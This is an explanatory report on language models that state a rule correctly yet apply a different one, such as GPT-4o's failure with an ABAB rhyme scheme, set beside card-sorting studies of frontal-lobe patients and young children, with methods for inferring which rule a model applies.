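# Language models that state a rule correctly and apply a different one

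## What it means to state one rule and apply another

Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, can usually explain rules such as what makes a poem a haiku or how to carry digits in long addition. But researchers have found models that explain a rule correctly and then give answers that break it, as well as models that follow a rule reliably but cannot put it into words. Decades earlier, psychologists observed something similar in patients with frontal-lobe damage who named the correct rule for sorting cards but kept sorting by the old one. Whether the evidence shows that models state and apply rules through separate pathways depends a good deal on what counts as a mismatch.

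In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) introduce their benchmark of such cases with an example. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line verse with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o supplied "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

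In this report, the stated rule is the one a person or model gives in words when asked what the task requires or what they are doing. The applied rule is the one that best predicts their answers, including answers on new cases. GPT-4o stated the ABAB scheme as the rule, but its answer did not fit that scheme.

The definition of a stated rule covers two questions that can have different answers: what the task requires and how the model chose its answer. GPT-4o described what the scheme requires, but nobody asked it how it had picked "soft". A model could in principle describe the scheme correctly and also report that it had ignored it. An experiment that asks only about the task can't show whether the model would report this.

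### Inferring a rule from answers

Experimenters have to infer which rule a model applied from its answers, and a single answer is weak evidence. GPT-4o's use of "soft" in the verse, for example, fits several explanations. The model may have chosen the word because it has nearly the same vowel as "frost" and "lost" in the neighbouring lines, or because it suits a cat, the subject of the line. It may also have been following the ABAB scheme and made an isolated error.

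Developmental psychologists have long worked on this problem. In the balance-scale task, a child sees blocks at various distances along the two arms of a scale and predicts which side, if either, will go down. Robert Siegler proposed a series of rules that children might use. A child using the simplest rule looks only at the number of blocks, while a child using the most advanced rule multiplies that number by the blocks' distance from the pivot. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) recount in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* that Siegler's method assigns each child the rule whose predictions best match the child's answers, and disregards the child's own explanations.

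If one side has both more blocks and the greater distance, every rule in the series gives the right answer, so the problem doesn't show which rule a child is using. The rules give different answers when there are three blocks one step from the pivot on the left and two blocks two steps from it on the right. A child who counts blocks will predict that the left side goes down. A child who adds blocks and distance gets four on each side and will predict balance. Multiplying them gives three on the left and four on the right, which correctly predicts that the right side goes down.

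A diagnostic item is a test case like this one, on which the stated rule and a rival rule give different answers. *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) uses a slightly looser definition, in which the candidate strategies' predictions must "differ sufficiently". Under either definition, someone with the wrong rule can get a perfect score on a test that has no diagnostic items.

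In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built a dataset called ArticulateRules, in which a model labels short strings of words "True" or "False" according to a simple hidden rule. They found that they had to alter the strings to determine a rule precisely. If the rule is "contains the word 'dog'", only a string containing "DOG" can show whether capitalization matters. Their other alterations include misspelling a word, translating it and moving it to another position.

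Even a model that matches a rule on every altered string may be using a slightly different one. Sherburn and colleagues imagine a model that looks for the word "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk". A test that leaves out "zyrpluk" could not distinguish it from a model that looks only for "lizard". They settle for a practical standard, such as 90 percent accuracy on kinds of alteration held back from training. This seems reasonable, but it means that the rule researchers attribute to a model is only the best candidate among those somebody thought to test.

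### Slips, rival rules and no stable rule

A model that states a rule correctly but gets some answers wrong may be following the rule and making occasional errors, or slips, as a person who knows how to add sometimes miscounts. It may instead be consistently following a different rule. Mancoridis and colleagues describe someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, and whose haikus are therefore all wrong in the same way. The model may also have no stable rule, so that its answers change with the wording of the question or from one attempt to the next.

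People often group these failures together, but strictly speaking, a model states one rule and applies another only if it consistently uses the other rule. A hypothetical experiment with a rule from ArticulateRules shows how to tell the failures apart. The model states that a string is "True" if it contains a digit, but the experimenter suspects that it answers "True" only if the string starts with a digit. Both rules give the same answer for strings that have no digit or start with one, so the experimenter needs strings whose first digit comes later, such as "rain pig 4 snow cat". These are "True" under the stated rule and "False" under the suspected rule.

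On 40 diagnostic strings, a model that follows its stated rule with a slip rate of 10 percent will give about 4 answers that match the rival rule. A model that follows the rival rule with the same slip rate will give about 36, and one that guesses will give about 20. Chance variation is small compared with these gaps. If slips are independent, the standard deviation of the count is about 1.9 for a model that follows either rule and 3.2 for one that guesses.

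The diagnostic strings are not enough by themselves, though, because a model that answers "False" to nearly everything will also match the rival on about 36 of the 40. The experimenter also needs ordinary strings as controls. The table gives the expected number of "True" answers on 40 strings of each kind, assuming 10 percent slips in every row except the guessing row.

| What the model does | Digit later in the string (diagnostic) | Digit at the start | No digit |
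|---|---|---|---|
| Follows "contains a digit" | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| Follows "starts with a digit" | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Follows "has a digit in the first three words" | 20 | 36 | 4 |
| Answers "False" regardless | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Guesses | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The row for "the first three words" assumes five-word strings, with the digit equally often in the second, third, fourth and fifth place. The total on the diagnostic strings is then the same as for guessing, but the answers depend on the digit's position. About 18 of the 20 strings with the digit in second or third place get "True", compared with about 2 of the 20 with the digit in fourth or fifth place.

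Overall accuracy doesn't show which rule a model applies. The model that follows "starts with a digit" gets 76 of the 120 strings right, or 63 percent. A model that follows the stated rule but makes mistakes on 37 percent of the strings would get the same score.

Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, make the same complaint about research on human decisions. According to one theory, people who have to judge which of two cities is larger choose the one they have heard of. Their choices often fit this strategy more than 80 percent of the time, but they tend to depart from it on pairs where it would give the wrong answer. If these departures were only slips, they should be just as common on pairs where the strategy gives the right answer, so people cannot be relying on the strategy alone.

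Moshagen and Hilbig ran simulations to see how often a standard statistical method finds the right strategy. They generated choices from three known strategies with a 10 percent error rate, and the method identified the correct one in at least 97.9 percent of the data sets. It left 99.9 percent of purely random data sets unclassified. Then they generated choices from a fourth strategy that was not on the method's list. The method assigned about 85 percent of these data sets to one of the wrong strategies, nearly always with apparently solid statistical support. When they also required a strategy to fit the data well in absolute terms, the share left unclassified rose to 95.5 percent, but the requirement excluded between 5.7 and 10.3 percent of the data sets from strategies that were on the list.

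A model that breaks its stated rule is applying a different one only if that other rule predicts the model's answers well, not just better than the stated rule does.

Showing that a model has no stable rule is harder, because a rule that nobody has thought of can look like noise. Repeating the questions helps, since a model with an unknown rule should mostly repeat its answers. But a model set to always pick the most likely answer will repeat itself anyway, so the experimenter also has to vary irrelevant wording. As another check, Mancoridis and colleagues have a model produce an example of a concept, then ask it in a separate query whether the example fits the concept. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model has conflicting notions of the concept, because a single mistaken notion would give the same verdict both times. Occasional disagreement is weaker evidence, since slips can also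 cause it.

### Scoring the statement and the application

If an experimenter scores the statement and the application separately, there are four possible results.

| | Correct application | Incorrect application |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct statement** | The model can both explain and use the rule | The model explains the rule and breaks it, as GPT-4o did |
| **Incorrect statement** | The model uses a rule that it cannot put into words, or reaches right answers by another route | The model has one wrong rule for both purposes, or two different wrong ones |

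Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, scored both the rules and the answers that models gave for a set of grid puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, writes down the rule, and applies it to a new grid. When OpenAI's model o3 received the puzzles as images and could run Python code, it wrote the intended rule on 40.0 percent of them but produced the right grid on only 29.2 percent. When it received the puzzles as text, about 27 percent of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong, or that worked on the examples through a pattern the designers had not intended.

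The table records whether o3's stated rules and grids were correct, so its figures don't measure how often o3 stated one rule and applied another. A model that states an unintended rule, applies it and happens to get the right grid is scored as wrong on the statement and correct on the application, even though it applied the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues compared the rules of o3 and two other models with their grids, and found that the grid, right or wrong, agreed with the model's own rule in over 90 percent of the cases they examined. Diagnostic items are needed to determine whether the stated and applied rules match.

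The basic measure of the mismatch is the share of cases in which a model applies a rule incorrectly, among those in which it states the rule correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call their version the potemkin rate and compute it over questions about concepts that the model has defined correctly. The measure leaves out cases with an incorrect statement because a model that faithfully applies its own wrong definition is at least consistent. But the rate is more informative when compared with the error rate for those excluded cases. If the two rates are equal, the model is no more likely to apply a rule correctly when it has stated the rule correctly.

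The measure also needs a correction for guessing. On a yes-or-no question a model with no idea how to apply the rule still gets half its answers right. Suppose that it applies the rule perfectly on some items and guesses on the remaining share *g*. Its error rate *e* is then *g*/2, so *g* = 2*e*. Mancoridis and colleagues accordingly double the error rate on tasks where chance accuracy is 50 percent, so that 0 stands for perfect performance and 1 for performance at chance. With *k* equally likely options the same reasoning gives

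corrected rate = *e* × *k* / (*k* − 1),

which means multiplying by 1.5 for the three possible answers on the balance scale. Finding a rhyme for "out" needs practically no correction, since a random word hardly ever rhymes with it. A corrected rate from yes-or-no questions and a raw rate from a writing task are therefore not quite the same kind of number.

The correction assumes that wrong answers come from guessing, so it can mislead when they come from a rival rule. On the 40 diagnostic strings, the model that follows "starts with a digit" has an error rate of 90 percent and a corrected rate of 1.8. This is far worse than chance, which is a sign of a rival rule or a fixed preference for one answer. Over all 120 strings, the same model has a corrected rate of about 0.73, so it appears to be guessing nearly three quarters of the time.

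### Dissociations

Psychologists speak of a dissociation when someone succeeds on one task and fails on another that seems to need the same knowledge. GPT-4o's verse is a very small example. A reliable dissociation shows that the two tasks differ in some demand that matters, but not that they draw on different knowledge or mechanisms. One task may simply be harder, and a single weakened system may manage the easy task but fail at the harder one, as when a patient can walk but not run. For a language model, stating a familiar definition may well be the easy task, because the definition probably appeared many times in its training text, while the model has to work out a new example for itself.

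A double dissociation is two dissociations in opposite directions, so one task being harder can't explain both. For example, people with a broken leg have trouble running but can throw, and people with a broken throwing arm have the opposite problem. Researchers have often gone further and taken a double dissociation as proof of separate systems, which happens to be right for arms and legs.

It is not generally safe to infer separate processes from a double dissociation. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process could mimic one. Juola and Plunkett (2022), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a neural network with a single route and a single mechanism. They attributed these to ordinary variation in performance. In a large enough collection of results, a few will be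 unusually bad on one task and a few on the other, and selecting those extremes produces a double dissociation.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, which they called reversed association, in which scores on the two tasks rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. A single process cannot produce this pattern if more of the process always moves the score on a given task in the same direction. An experimenter has to defend that assumption about the tasks.

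A double dissociation between stating and applying rules requires cases where a rule is stated correctly but misapplied, and cases where a rule is applied correctly but misstated. If the two sets of cases involve different rules, they are only weak evidence that stating and applying draw on separate knowledge. A speaker with a single store of knowledge would show both patterns, because some rules are harder to apply and others are harder to state. For example, a sonnet is easy to define but hard to write, while the order of adjectives in "a big red ball" is easy to get right but hard to explain. A more convincing experiment would test the same rule throughout. It would find one model that can apply the rule but not state it and another that can state it but not apply it, or two ways of interfering with a single model that produce these two results.

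### Terms for language models

A language model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. In-context learning is picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. Both methods let an experimenter teach a model a rule without putting it into words, so the model cannot state the rule by copying it from the prompt. Sherburn and colleagues put 64 labelled strings in the prompt in some tests, and in others they fine-tuned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on a few hundred solved problems.

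Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, makes it harder to separate stating a rule from applying it. A model that writes out the rule first can use that statement when it produces the answer. To test whether the model can apply the rule without this help, an experimenter has to ask it to answer without writing any reasoning first.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers that represents the input at a given layer and word position. A subspace is a small set of directions within the activations that a researcher can read or change separately from the rest. A researcher cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it uses the same internal representation to state a rule and to apply it. With access to the activations, the researcher can look for a subspace that encodes the rule, alter it,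 and see whether this changes the stated rule, the applied rule, or both.

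## Patients and children who name the sorting rule and sort by another

Psychologists have long asked whether people use separate mechanisms to state a rule and to apply it, and they began decades before anyone could look for a rule in a language model's activations. They had to rely on behaviour, and much of their evidence comes from card-sorting tests given to young children and to patients with brain damage.

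### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

David Grant, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, invented the test as a human counterpart to experiments in which animals learn a rule that then suddenly changes. Kolb (2022) describes the procedure in *Brenda Milner*. The examiner lays out four reference cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. Each of the other 128 cards shows one to four copies of one of these shapes in one of these colours. The participant places each card in front of a reference card, and the examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect". The first rule is to match by colour. Once the participant has sorted ten cards in a row correctly, which completes a category, the examiner switches to shape without saying so, and later to number. The three rules then repeat, and the test ends when the participant has completed six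 categories or run out of cards.

A card with two red crosses matches the red triangle in colour, the green stars in number and the yellow crosses in shape, so where a participant puts it indicates which rule they are using. A card with one red star is less informative because it matches the red triangle in both colour and number. If the deck contains every combination equally often, 24 of every 64 cards separate all three rules. A participant who keeps sorting by colour after the correct rule has changed to shape will still hear "correct" on one card in four, because both rules put those cards in the same place.

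Psychologists call it perseveration when someone keeps following a rule after it has stopped being correct. Brenda Milner, a psychologist at the Montreal Neurological Institute, made it famous as a sign of frontal-lobe damage. She got the card-sorting test from Grant and gave it to patients before and after surgeons removed parts of their brains, in most cases to treat epilepsy. According to a Spanish summary of her 1963 paper, *Effects of Different Brain Lesions on Card Sorting*, she tested 71 patients before and after surgery, and another 23 whose operations were longer ago.

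The result depended on where the surgeons had operated. Some patients lost tissue from the dorsolateral frontal cortex, on the upper outer surface of the frontal lobes. Kolb reports that their scores were slightly but not significantly low before surgery and very low afterwards. None of them got past the third round of sorting. They tended to keep sorting by the rule that had just stopped being correct. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, did as well as healthy people, and so did those with damage to the temporal lobes or further back. The side of the damage made no significant difference. Milner had tested the same people before their operations, so their epilepsy is unlikely to explain the drop.

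In *Contrasting Cortical and Subcortical Activations*, Rogers, Andrews and colleagues (2000) point out that some patients with frontal damage do well on the test and some with damage elsewhere do badly, although they think that on balance frontal damage impairs performance. They also argue that patients can get stuck in more than one way. Someone who has been sorting by colour has learned to pay attention to colour in general, and has also learned that putting particular colours in particular places leads to success. To change rules, the person has to overcome both habits.

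In monkeys, damage to one frontal area disrupts the ability to shift attention to a new feature, such as colour instead of shape, while damage to another disrupts the ability to reverse which of two familiar stimuli is correct. Each kind of damage spares the other ability. Rogers and colleagues found a similar split when they scanned 12 healthy volunteers. Blood flow rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex when the volunteers had to attend to a new feature, and in the left caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, when they had to make a reversal. Two patients who both keep sorting by colour may therefore be doing so for different reasons.

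### Patients who seem to know better

A patient who keeps sorting by the old rule may not have noticed that the rule has changed, so perseveration alone doesn't show a mismatch between stated and applied rules. But some patients reportedly name the correct rule, or say "wrong" as they put a card down, and still keep sorting by the old rule. Later writers usually trace this claim to a 1962 symposium at Pennsylvania State University. Its proceedings, published in 1964, include chapters by Milner, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, and the Soviet neuropsychologists Alexander Luria and Evgenia Homskaya.

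The patients' remarks don't all show the same knowledge. A patient who says "wrong" may realize that the card is in the wrong place without knowing where it should go, or may just be anticipating the examiner's reply. A patient who says cards can go by colour, shape or number knows the options but perhaps not which one is currently correct. Only a patient who says the rule is now shape and then sorts by colour has stated one rule and applied another.

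Nobody seems to have counted the patients who named the sorting rule and sorted by another. The claim appears to rest on clinical remarks about individuals. Kolb's list of the new findings in Milner's 1964 chapter includes patients with normal intelligence who did badly on the tests, but no tally of patients who could name the sorting rule. The nearest item is a maze made of nail heads, in which participants had to go back one step after each mistake and were not allowed to move diagonally. Patients with frontal damage broke these rules far more often than anyone else, but having heard the rules doesn't mean they could still state them. Teuber (1972), in *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions*, thought researchers had learned a good deal about where in the frontal lobes damage produced each symptom, and much less about what the symptoms meant.

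In *An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance Produced by a Left Frontal Arachnoidal Endothelioma*, Luria, Pribram and Homskaya (1964) describe in detail a mismatch between words and actions, though in a single patient and on tasks other than card sorting. The patient was a 43-year-old office worker with a large tumour pressing on her frontal lobes. In one task she had to tap twice whenever the examiner tapped once. She repeated the instruction correctly and then tapped once. Asked what she was supposed to do, she replied, "When you tap once, I tap twice." Asked how she had tapped, she said she had tapped the correct number of times.

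She knew what the task required but was wrong about what she was doing. Her errors were consistent enough to suggest that she was following a different rule, which was to copy the examiner. When the examiner raised a finger and she was supposed to make a fist, she raised a finger.

She seems to have understood the instructions at least in part, although she often echoed what people said to her and answered "Hello, dear" with "Hello dear". To turn "When I tap once, you tap twice" into her own version, she had to exchange "I" and "you", which a pure echo would not do. But her grasp of the instructions was not solid, and the rule she stated could drift, sometimes towards what she had just done or seen. Once, after wrongly raising her finger, she said that the examiner had asked for this. In another task, she had to tap once when she saw a cross. She stated this rule correctly several times while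 doing nothing, and eventually said that she had to show the cross.

The most dramatic mismatch came when she had to raise her left hand at the word "one" and her right hand at "two". The examiners first had her practise answering "left" or "right" without moving, and she got eight in a row correct. When she had to speak and move together, she answered "two" with "right" but raised her left hand. She had some weakness on her right side, which may have made her less likely to raise her right hand.

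Luria and colleagues asked her to lay out a row of draughts pieces in the order black, white, white, and to say the colours aloud. She said the right sequence while laying down alternating pairs of black and white. A written sign showing the sequence didn't help. But when the examiners wrote the word "black" in black and the word "white" in white, she laid out the row correctly. If she had simply lost the link between words and actions, it's not obvious why changing the ink would have restored it, although she may just have been copying the colours she saw.

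Luria and colleagues describe this separation of words and movements as typical, and they checked their results on other patients with frontal damage, but their evidence comes mainly from one very sick woman. She tired quickly, had swelling throughout the left half of her brain and died a day after her operation. Some cases are much milder. In what the psychologist John Duncan called goal neglect, people understand an instruction and can repeat it but fail to act on it.

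### Telling patients the rules

If patients fail at card sorting because they don't know the rules, telling them the rules should help. Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000), in *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with focal frontal and posterior brain damage*, tried this with 46 patients, each with a single area of brain damage, which was frontal in 35 and elsewhere in 11. They excluded people with severe language problems and also tested 16 healthy people. They divided the frontal patients into three groups by where the damage was: dorsolateral (six on the right and six on the left), superior medial, on the upper part of the inner surface (13), and inferior medial, on the lower part (10). A few patients in the dorsolateral group instead had damage to the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex.

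Everyone began with the standard test, using all 128 cards. The examiner then told them that the cards could be sorted by colour, number or shape, and gave them 64 more. Only the patients did a last round of 64 cards. The examiner reminded them of the three rules, told them to start with colour, and announced each rule change without naming the new rule.

| What the examiner revealed | Dorsolateral and superior medial groups | Inferior medial group |
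|---|---|---|
| Only whether each card was correct | Completed fewer categories than healthy people and perseverated more | Did about as well as healthy people |
| The three possible rules | Still completed fewer categories and perseverated more | Completed fewer categories than healthy people, without perseverating more |
| The three rules, and when the rule changed | More than doubled their categories, but still tended to do worse than the other patients | Did nearly perfectly |

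Patients with damage outside the frontal region did as well as healthy people in both rounds that the two groups shared. Nine frontal patients, however, never completed the first category of the standard test, which requires ten correct cards in a row. They settled on a wrong rule at the start and kept using it, so perseveration does not always depend on a run of earlier successes.

The inferior medial group had a different problem, set loss, which Stuss and colleagues defined as an error after at least three correct cards in a row. Once these patients knew the rules, their average rose from 1.7 set losses over 128 cards to 2.6 over 64 cards, roughly three times as many per card. These errors look more like slips in applying the right rule than like attachment to an old one. Stuss and colleagues suggest that being told the rules made these patients think about something they had been doing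 automatically. That is speculative, but it fits an earlier study in which patients who had had frontal lobotomies got worse after hearing the rules.

For the other three frontal groups, knowing the rules was not enough to sort correctly. Stuss and colleagues note, without giving a number, that many of the patients had named the three categories unprompted. They conclude that most frontal patients have trouble using knowledge rather than acquiring it. They contrast this with an earlier finding that 62 percent of people with schizophrenia who had done badly on the test improved after just hearing the rules.

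This conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the examiner never told the patients which rule was currently correct, except for the first colour category in the last round. A patient who knew all three rules still had to work out which one applied from the responses "correct" and "incorrect", and remember which ones had already failed. So patients could have known the rules without knowing which one was correct when they made an error. The gains in the last round are also hard to interpret, because everyone went through the rounds in the same order and had sorted 192 cards by then. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

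### Three-year-olds and the shape game

Developmental psychologists use a simpler test, in which the experimenter tells the child the rule. *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) describes it in detail. The experimenter sets out two target cards, such as a blue rabbit and a red boat, and gives the child red rabbits and blue boats to sort. The child first plays the colour game, in which red cards go with the red boat and blue cards with the blue rabbit. The experimenter then introduces the shape game, in which rabbits go with the rabbit and boats with the boat. Every card shows which rule the child is using, because it goes with a different target in each game.

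Three-year-olds have little difficulty with the first game, whichever rules it uses. After the rules change, most keep sorting by the old ones, even though the experimenter repeats the new ones before every card. Most five-year-olds switch without trouble.

Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) found that the younger children could still answer questions about the new game. A child asked where the rabbits go in the shape game points to the rabbit, but when handed a red rabbit a moment later, the same child puts it with the red boat. This is a much better example of the mismatch than anything in the studies of frontal patients, because the experimenter tells the child which rule is correct, asks about it, and then sees the child break it in a way that another rule predicts.

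Zelazo and colleagues found that three- and four-year-olds usually did well with four rules at once, as long as the rules never called for different responses to the same card, so having too many rules to remember doesn't explain the children's failure. The new rule isn't too hard in itself either, since children can sort by shape if shape comes first.

But the child can answer "Where do the rabbits go?" without thinking about colour, because the question mentions only a shape. The card shows a red rabbit, and the child has just spent several turns putting red things with the red boat. To sort it correctly, the child has to follow the new rule while the old one competes with it.

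An earlier experiment has a similar weakness. Zelazo and colleagues recount that Zelazo and Reznick (1991) gave children pictures of things such as a telephone or a snowman, with one box for things found inside the house and another for things found outside. Children who had just turned three could sort the pictures and say whether each thing belonged indoors or outdoors. Children a few months younger could answer the question but not sort the pictures. They had no earlier rule to keep following, so perseveration can't fully explain failures of this kind. But a child can answer the question knowing only that snowmen are found outdoors. To sort the picture, the child also has to remember which box is for outdoor things. The correct answers therefore show that the children understood the pictures, but not necessarily that they could state the rule.

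Munakata and Yerys (2001) added the missing conflict to the question by naming both features of the card, as in "Where do the red rabbits go?" rather than "Where do the rabbits go?" In the shape game the right answer is the rabbit, but the word "red" pulls the child towards the red boat, as the colour of the card does. With these questions, the gap between what children seemed to know and what they did largely disappeared, because the children who sorted by the old rule tended to answer by it too.

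Three-year-olds may get a question about red rabbits wrong because its wording is longer and odder. Asking it during the first game would test this, since colour is then the correct rule and the children have had no chance to form a habit of sorting by shape. If they answer well then but badly after the rule changes, the wording does not explain their errors.

### Separate systems or one weak rule

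According to the separate-systems account, people store or process the knowledge they use for speech separately from the knowledge they use for action. A child could then have the new rule in the system used for answering questions while the system that guides sorting still has the old one. Luria and colleagues held a similar view. They believed that speech gradually comes to direct children's actions as they grow up, first through other people's instructions and later also through what children say to themselves, and that frontal damage disrupts this control.

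The graded-strength account holds that the same representation of a rule serves both speech and action, but can be strong enough for an easy task and too weak for a hard one. Suppose the new rule has a strength of 0.4 in a child's mind. The question about rabbits requires a strength of 0.3, because little competes with the right answer, so the child passes. Sorting the red rabbit card requires 0.6, because the child must overcome the habit of sorting by colour, so the child fails. A question about red rabbits contains the same conflict, so if it also requires 0.6, the child fails it too.

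Real children are not quite so regular, so we assume that the strength of the rule varies from moment to moment, with a normal distribution around its average and a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the chance that the rule is strong enough for each task.

| Average strength of the new rule | "Where do the rabbits go?" (needs 0.3) | A red rabbit to sort (needs 0.6) | "Where do the red rabbits go?" (needs 0.6) |
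|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.7 | Over 99% | 84% | 84% |

If the rule has an average strength of 0.4 and the variations are independent, a child who gets one easy question and one card has about an 82 percent chance of answering correctly and sorting wrongly, and less than a half percent chance of the reverse. A single weak rule can therefore reliably produce a large dissociation in one direction, but only rarely in the other.

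Morton and Munakata (2002), in *Active versus latent representations*, built neural networks that behave this way. As Zelazo and colleagues describe it, the card-sorting network has inputs for the card's features, the words of the instructions and the relevant rule. These feed into an internal layer and then into an output layer that represents the sorting trays. When two connected units are active at the same time, the connection between them strengthens, so each card the network sorts by colour makes it more likely to sort the next one by colour. Morton and Munakata call this built-up bias latent memory.

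Another group of units, standing for the prefrontal cortex, keeps the current rule in active memory. These units excite themselves, so they stay active after the instruction is gone. Morton and Munakata simulated growing up by making these self-connections stronger. When the connections were weak, the network sorted perfectly until the rule changed and then kept using the old rule, but it switched when they were stronger. They argue that children seem to know more than they show because the usual questions involve less conflict between active and latent memory than sorting the cards does.

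Morton and Munakata's network contains two kinds of memory, active and latent, but on the graded-strength account this is not a division between speech and action. Active memory supports the right response whether the conflict is large or small, and latent memory can interfere in either case. O'Reilly, Noelle and colleagues (2002) divide a related model in much the same way, into frontal activity and learned associations. By damaging different parts of it, they reproduced a double dissociation that other researchers had found with orbital and dorsolateral lesions.

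The two accounts make opposite predictions about questions that contain conflict, such as where red rabbits go in the shape game. If speech has its own intact copy of the new rule, a child should be able to answer correctly. If there is only one weak rule, the child should get the question wrong about as often as they missort the card. The results of Munakata and Yerys favour the single weak rule. A defender of separate systems could reply that the verbal system has its own trouble with conflict, but then it is no longer clear what the separation explains.

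The children usually answer the questions by pointing, which is a further difficulty for the separate-systems account. A child who points to the rabbit and then puts a red rabbit with the red boat has made two hand movements towards the same pair of targets. Although the question is in words, the correct answer and the sorting error are both actions, so a division between speech and action doesn't separate them.

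Children may instead know the new rule but be unable to suppress the old response. This explanation requires neither a weak rule nor a separate verbal system. Diamond's commentary *Looking closely at infants* takes a similar position on a task in which a baby repeatedly finds a toy in one place, watches someone hide it in another, and still reaches for the first place. She attributes success to working memory together with inhibition, and argues that both infants and adults can intend one action and perform another.

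Response times help distinguish weak knowledge of the current rule from weak inhibition of the old one. Easy questions leave nothing to suppress, so if perseveration came only from weak inhibition, children who perseverate should answer them as fast as children who switch. The graded-strength account predicts slower answers, because children who perseverate hold the current rule less firmly. Among 26 children of about six who took a harder, computerized version of the test, the half who perseverated answered nearly all the easy questions correctly but took about 0.3 seconds longer than the half who switched. The difference remained after adjustments for age and general speed, and it appeared even in the first game, when there was no old rule to suppress. This is good evidence that correct answers can hide differences in how firmly children hold a rule. With so few children, though, it doesn't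 rule out some other difference between the groups, such as attentiveness.

Zelazo and colleagues think a three-year-old has both pairs of rules but lacks a higher rule for choosing between them, such as "if we're playing shape, then rabbits go here". They consider this a bigger problem than the strength of the new rule. Without the higher rule, the wording of a question or the child's current habit determines which pair the child uses. As in the separate-systems account, the two pieces of knowledge are unconnected, but here each can guide either answers or actions.

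Zelazo and colleagues also found signs that when children choose one rule over another, they suppress the rule they rejected, and that this suppression lasts. A child who has been sorting by colour would then find shape harder to use and colour hard to give up. Morton and Munakata's network has no separate mechanism for inhibition, so it would have to produce this effect through competition among its units.

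The main weakness of the graded-strength account is that it can be made to fit too many results. When a child passes one task and fails another, a psychologist can always say that the second needs more strength. The numbers 0.3 and 0.6 in the example explain nothing unless someone can determine them without looking at which tasks children fail. Munakata and Yerys partly met this objection by deliberately varying the amount of conflict and predicting what would happen. The response times are another independent measure. A simulation is weaker support, because a network with adjustable connections may perseverate like a child for a different reason.

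The opposite pattern, in which children sort correctly by the new rule but can't answer the easy question about it, would be strong evidence against the account. None of the card-sorting results described above show it, although research on implicit learning has found people who seem to follow rules they can't state.

For the frontal patients, it is less clear which account is right. Warnings about each change helped the patients Stuss and colleagues tested. This makes sense if outside support can strengthen a weak rule or weaken its rival, but it is also compatible with a damaged connection between a verbal system and an action system. Luria and colleagues suggest that instructions fail to set up a firm, dominant pattern of activity in the patient's brain, which sounds more like a weak rule than a separate one.

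The woman who said "right" and raised her left hand is probably the hardest case for the graded-strength account, because she gave the correct word and the wrong movement at the same moment, in response to the same signal. The account could still explain this if the movement demanded more than the word did. She had just practised the words on their own, and she had a strong tendency to repeat movements. To test this explanation, the examiners would have needed to give her the same practice with her hands as with the words, then check whether her words went wrong as often as her hands.

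## Models that define a category correctly and classify by something else

Researchers can ask a language model for a rule, and for answers that depend on it, far more often than Luria could test his patient. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that a model's answers may not match the rule it states. They showed GPT-4 a few inputs with their outputs and asked it for a rule that turns one into the other. In the MiniSCAN puzzles, the inputs are commands made of invented words such as "dax", and the outputs are sequences of English words such as "RED". A separate program tested GPT-4's proposed rules on the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best one based on the examples it got wrong.

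When the program applied GPT-4's final rules to new inputs, it got every input right in 85 percent of the MiniSCAN tasks. GPT-4 did so in almost none of the tasks when it applied the rules itself, and asking it to reason step by step did not raise its accuracy to the program's level.

The measure is strict, however. A model that gets each input right 80 percent of the time has only an 11 percent chance of getting ten in a row right. Applying a MiniSCAN rule also takes many steps, and the model can make a mistake at any of them. Qiu and colleagues don't expect a language model to execute rules as reliably as a program, though they consider the gap too large to dismiss. Their result shows that GPT-4 applied its rules badly, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 was following different ones.

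Later work confirms that having the right knowledge is often not enough to answer correctly. *KLEAR* (2026) compares Korean-language questions that require the same knowledge but differ in how hard it is to apply. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge made up 37.3 percent of the errors at the easiest level and 76.9 percent at the hardest. Eight models that received the necessary knowledge in the prompt got only 62.7 to 94.3 percent of the hardest questions right. These errors can't come from missing knowledge, but harder questions also give models more chances to make mistakes.

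### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues, who found GPT-4o rhyming "soft" with "out", also argue that language models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. A teacher can test whether a student understands haikus with a few questions, because students tend to get haikus wrong in a small number of predictable ways. If a model can go wrong in other ways, the same questions may not reveal its misunderstanding.

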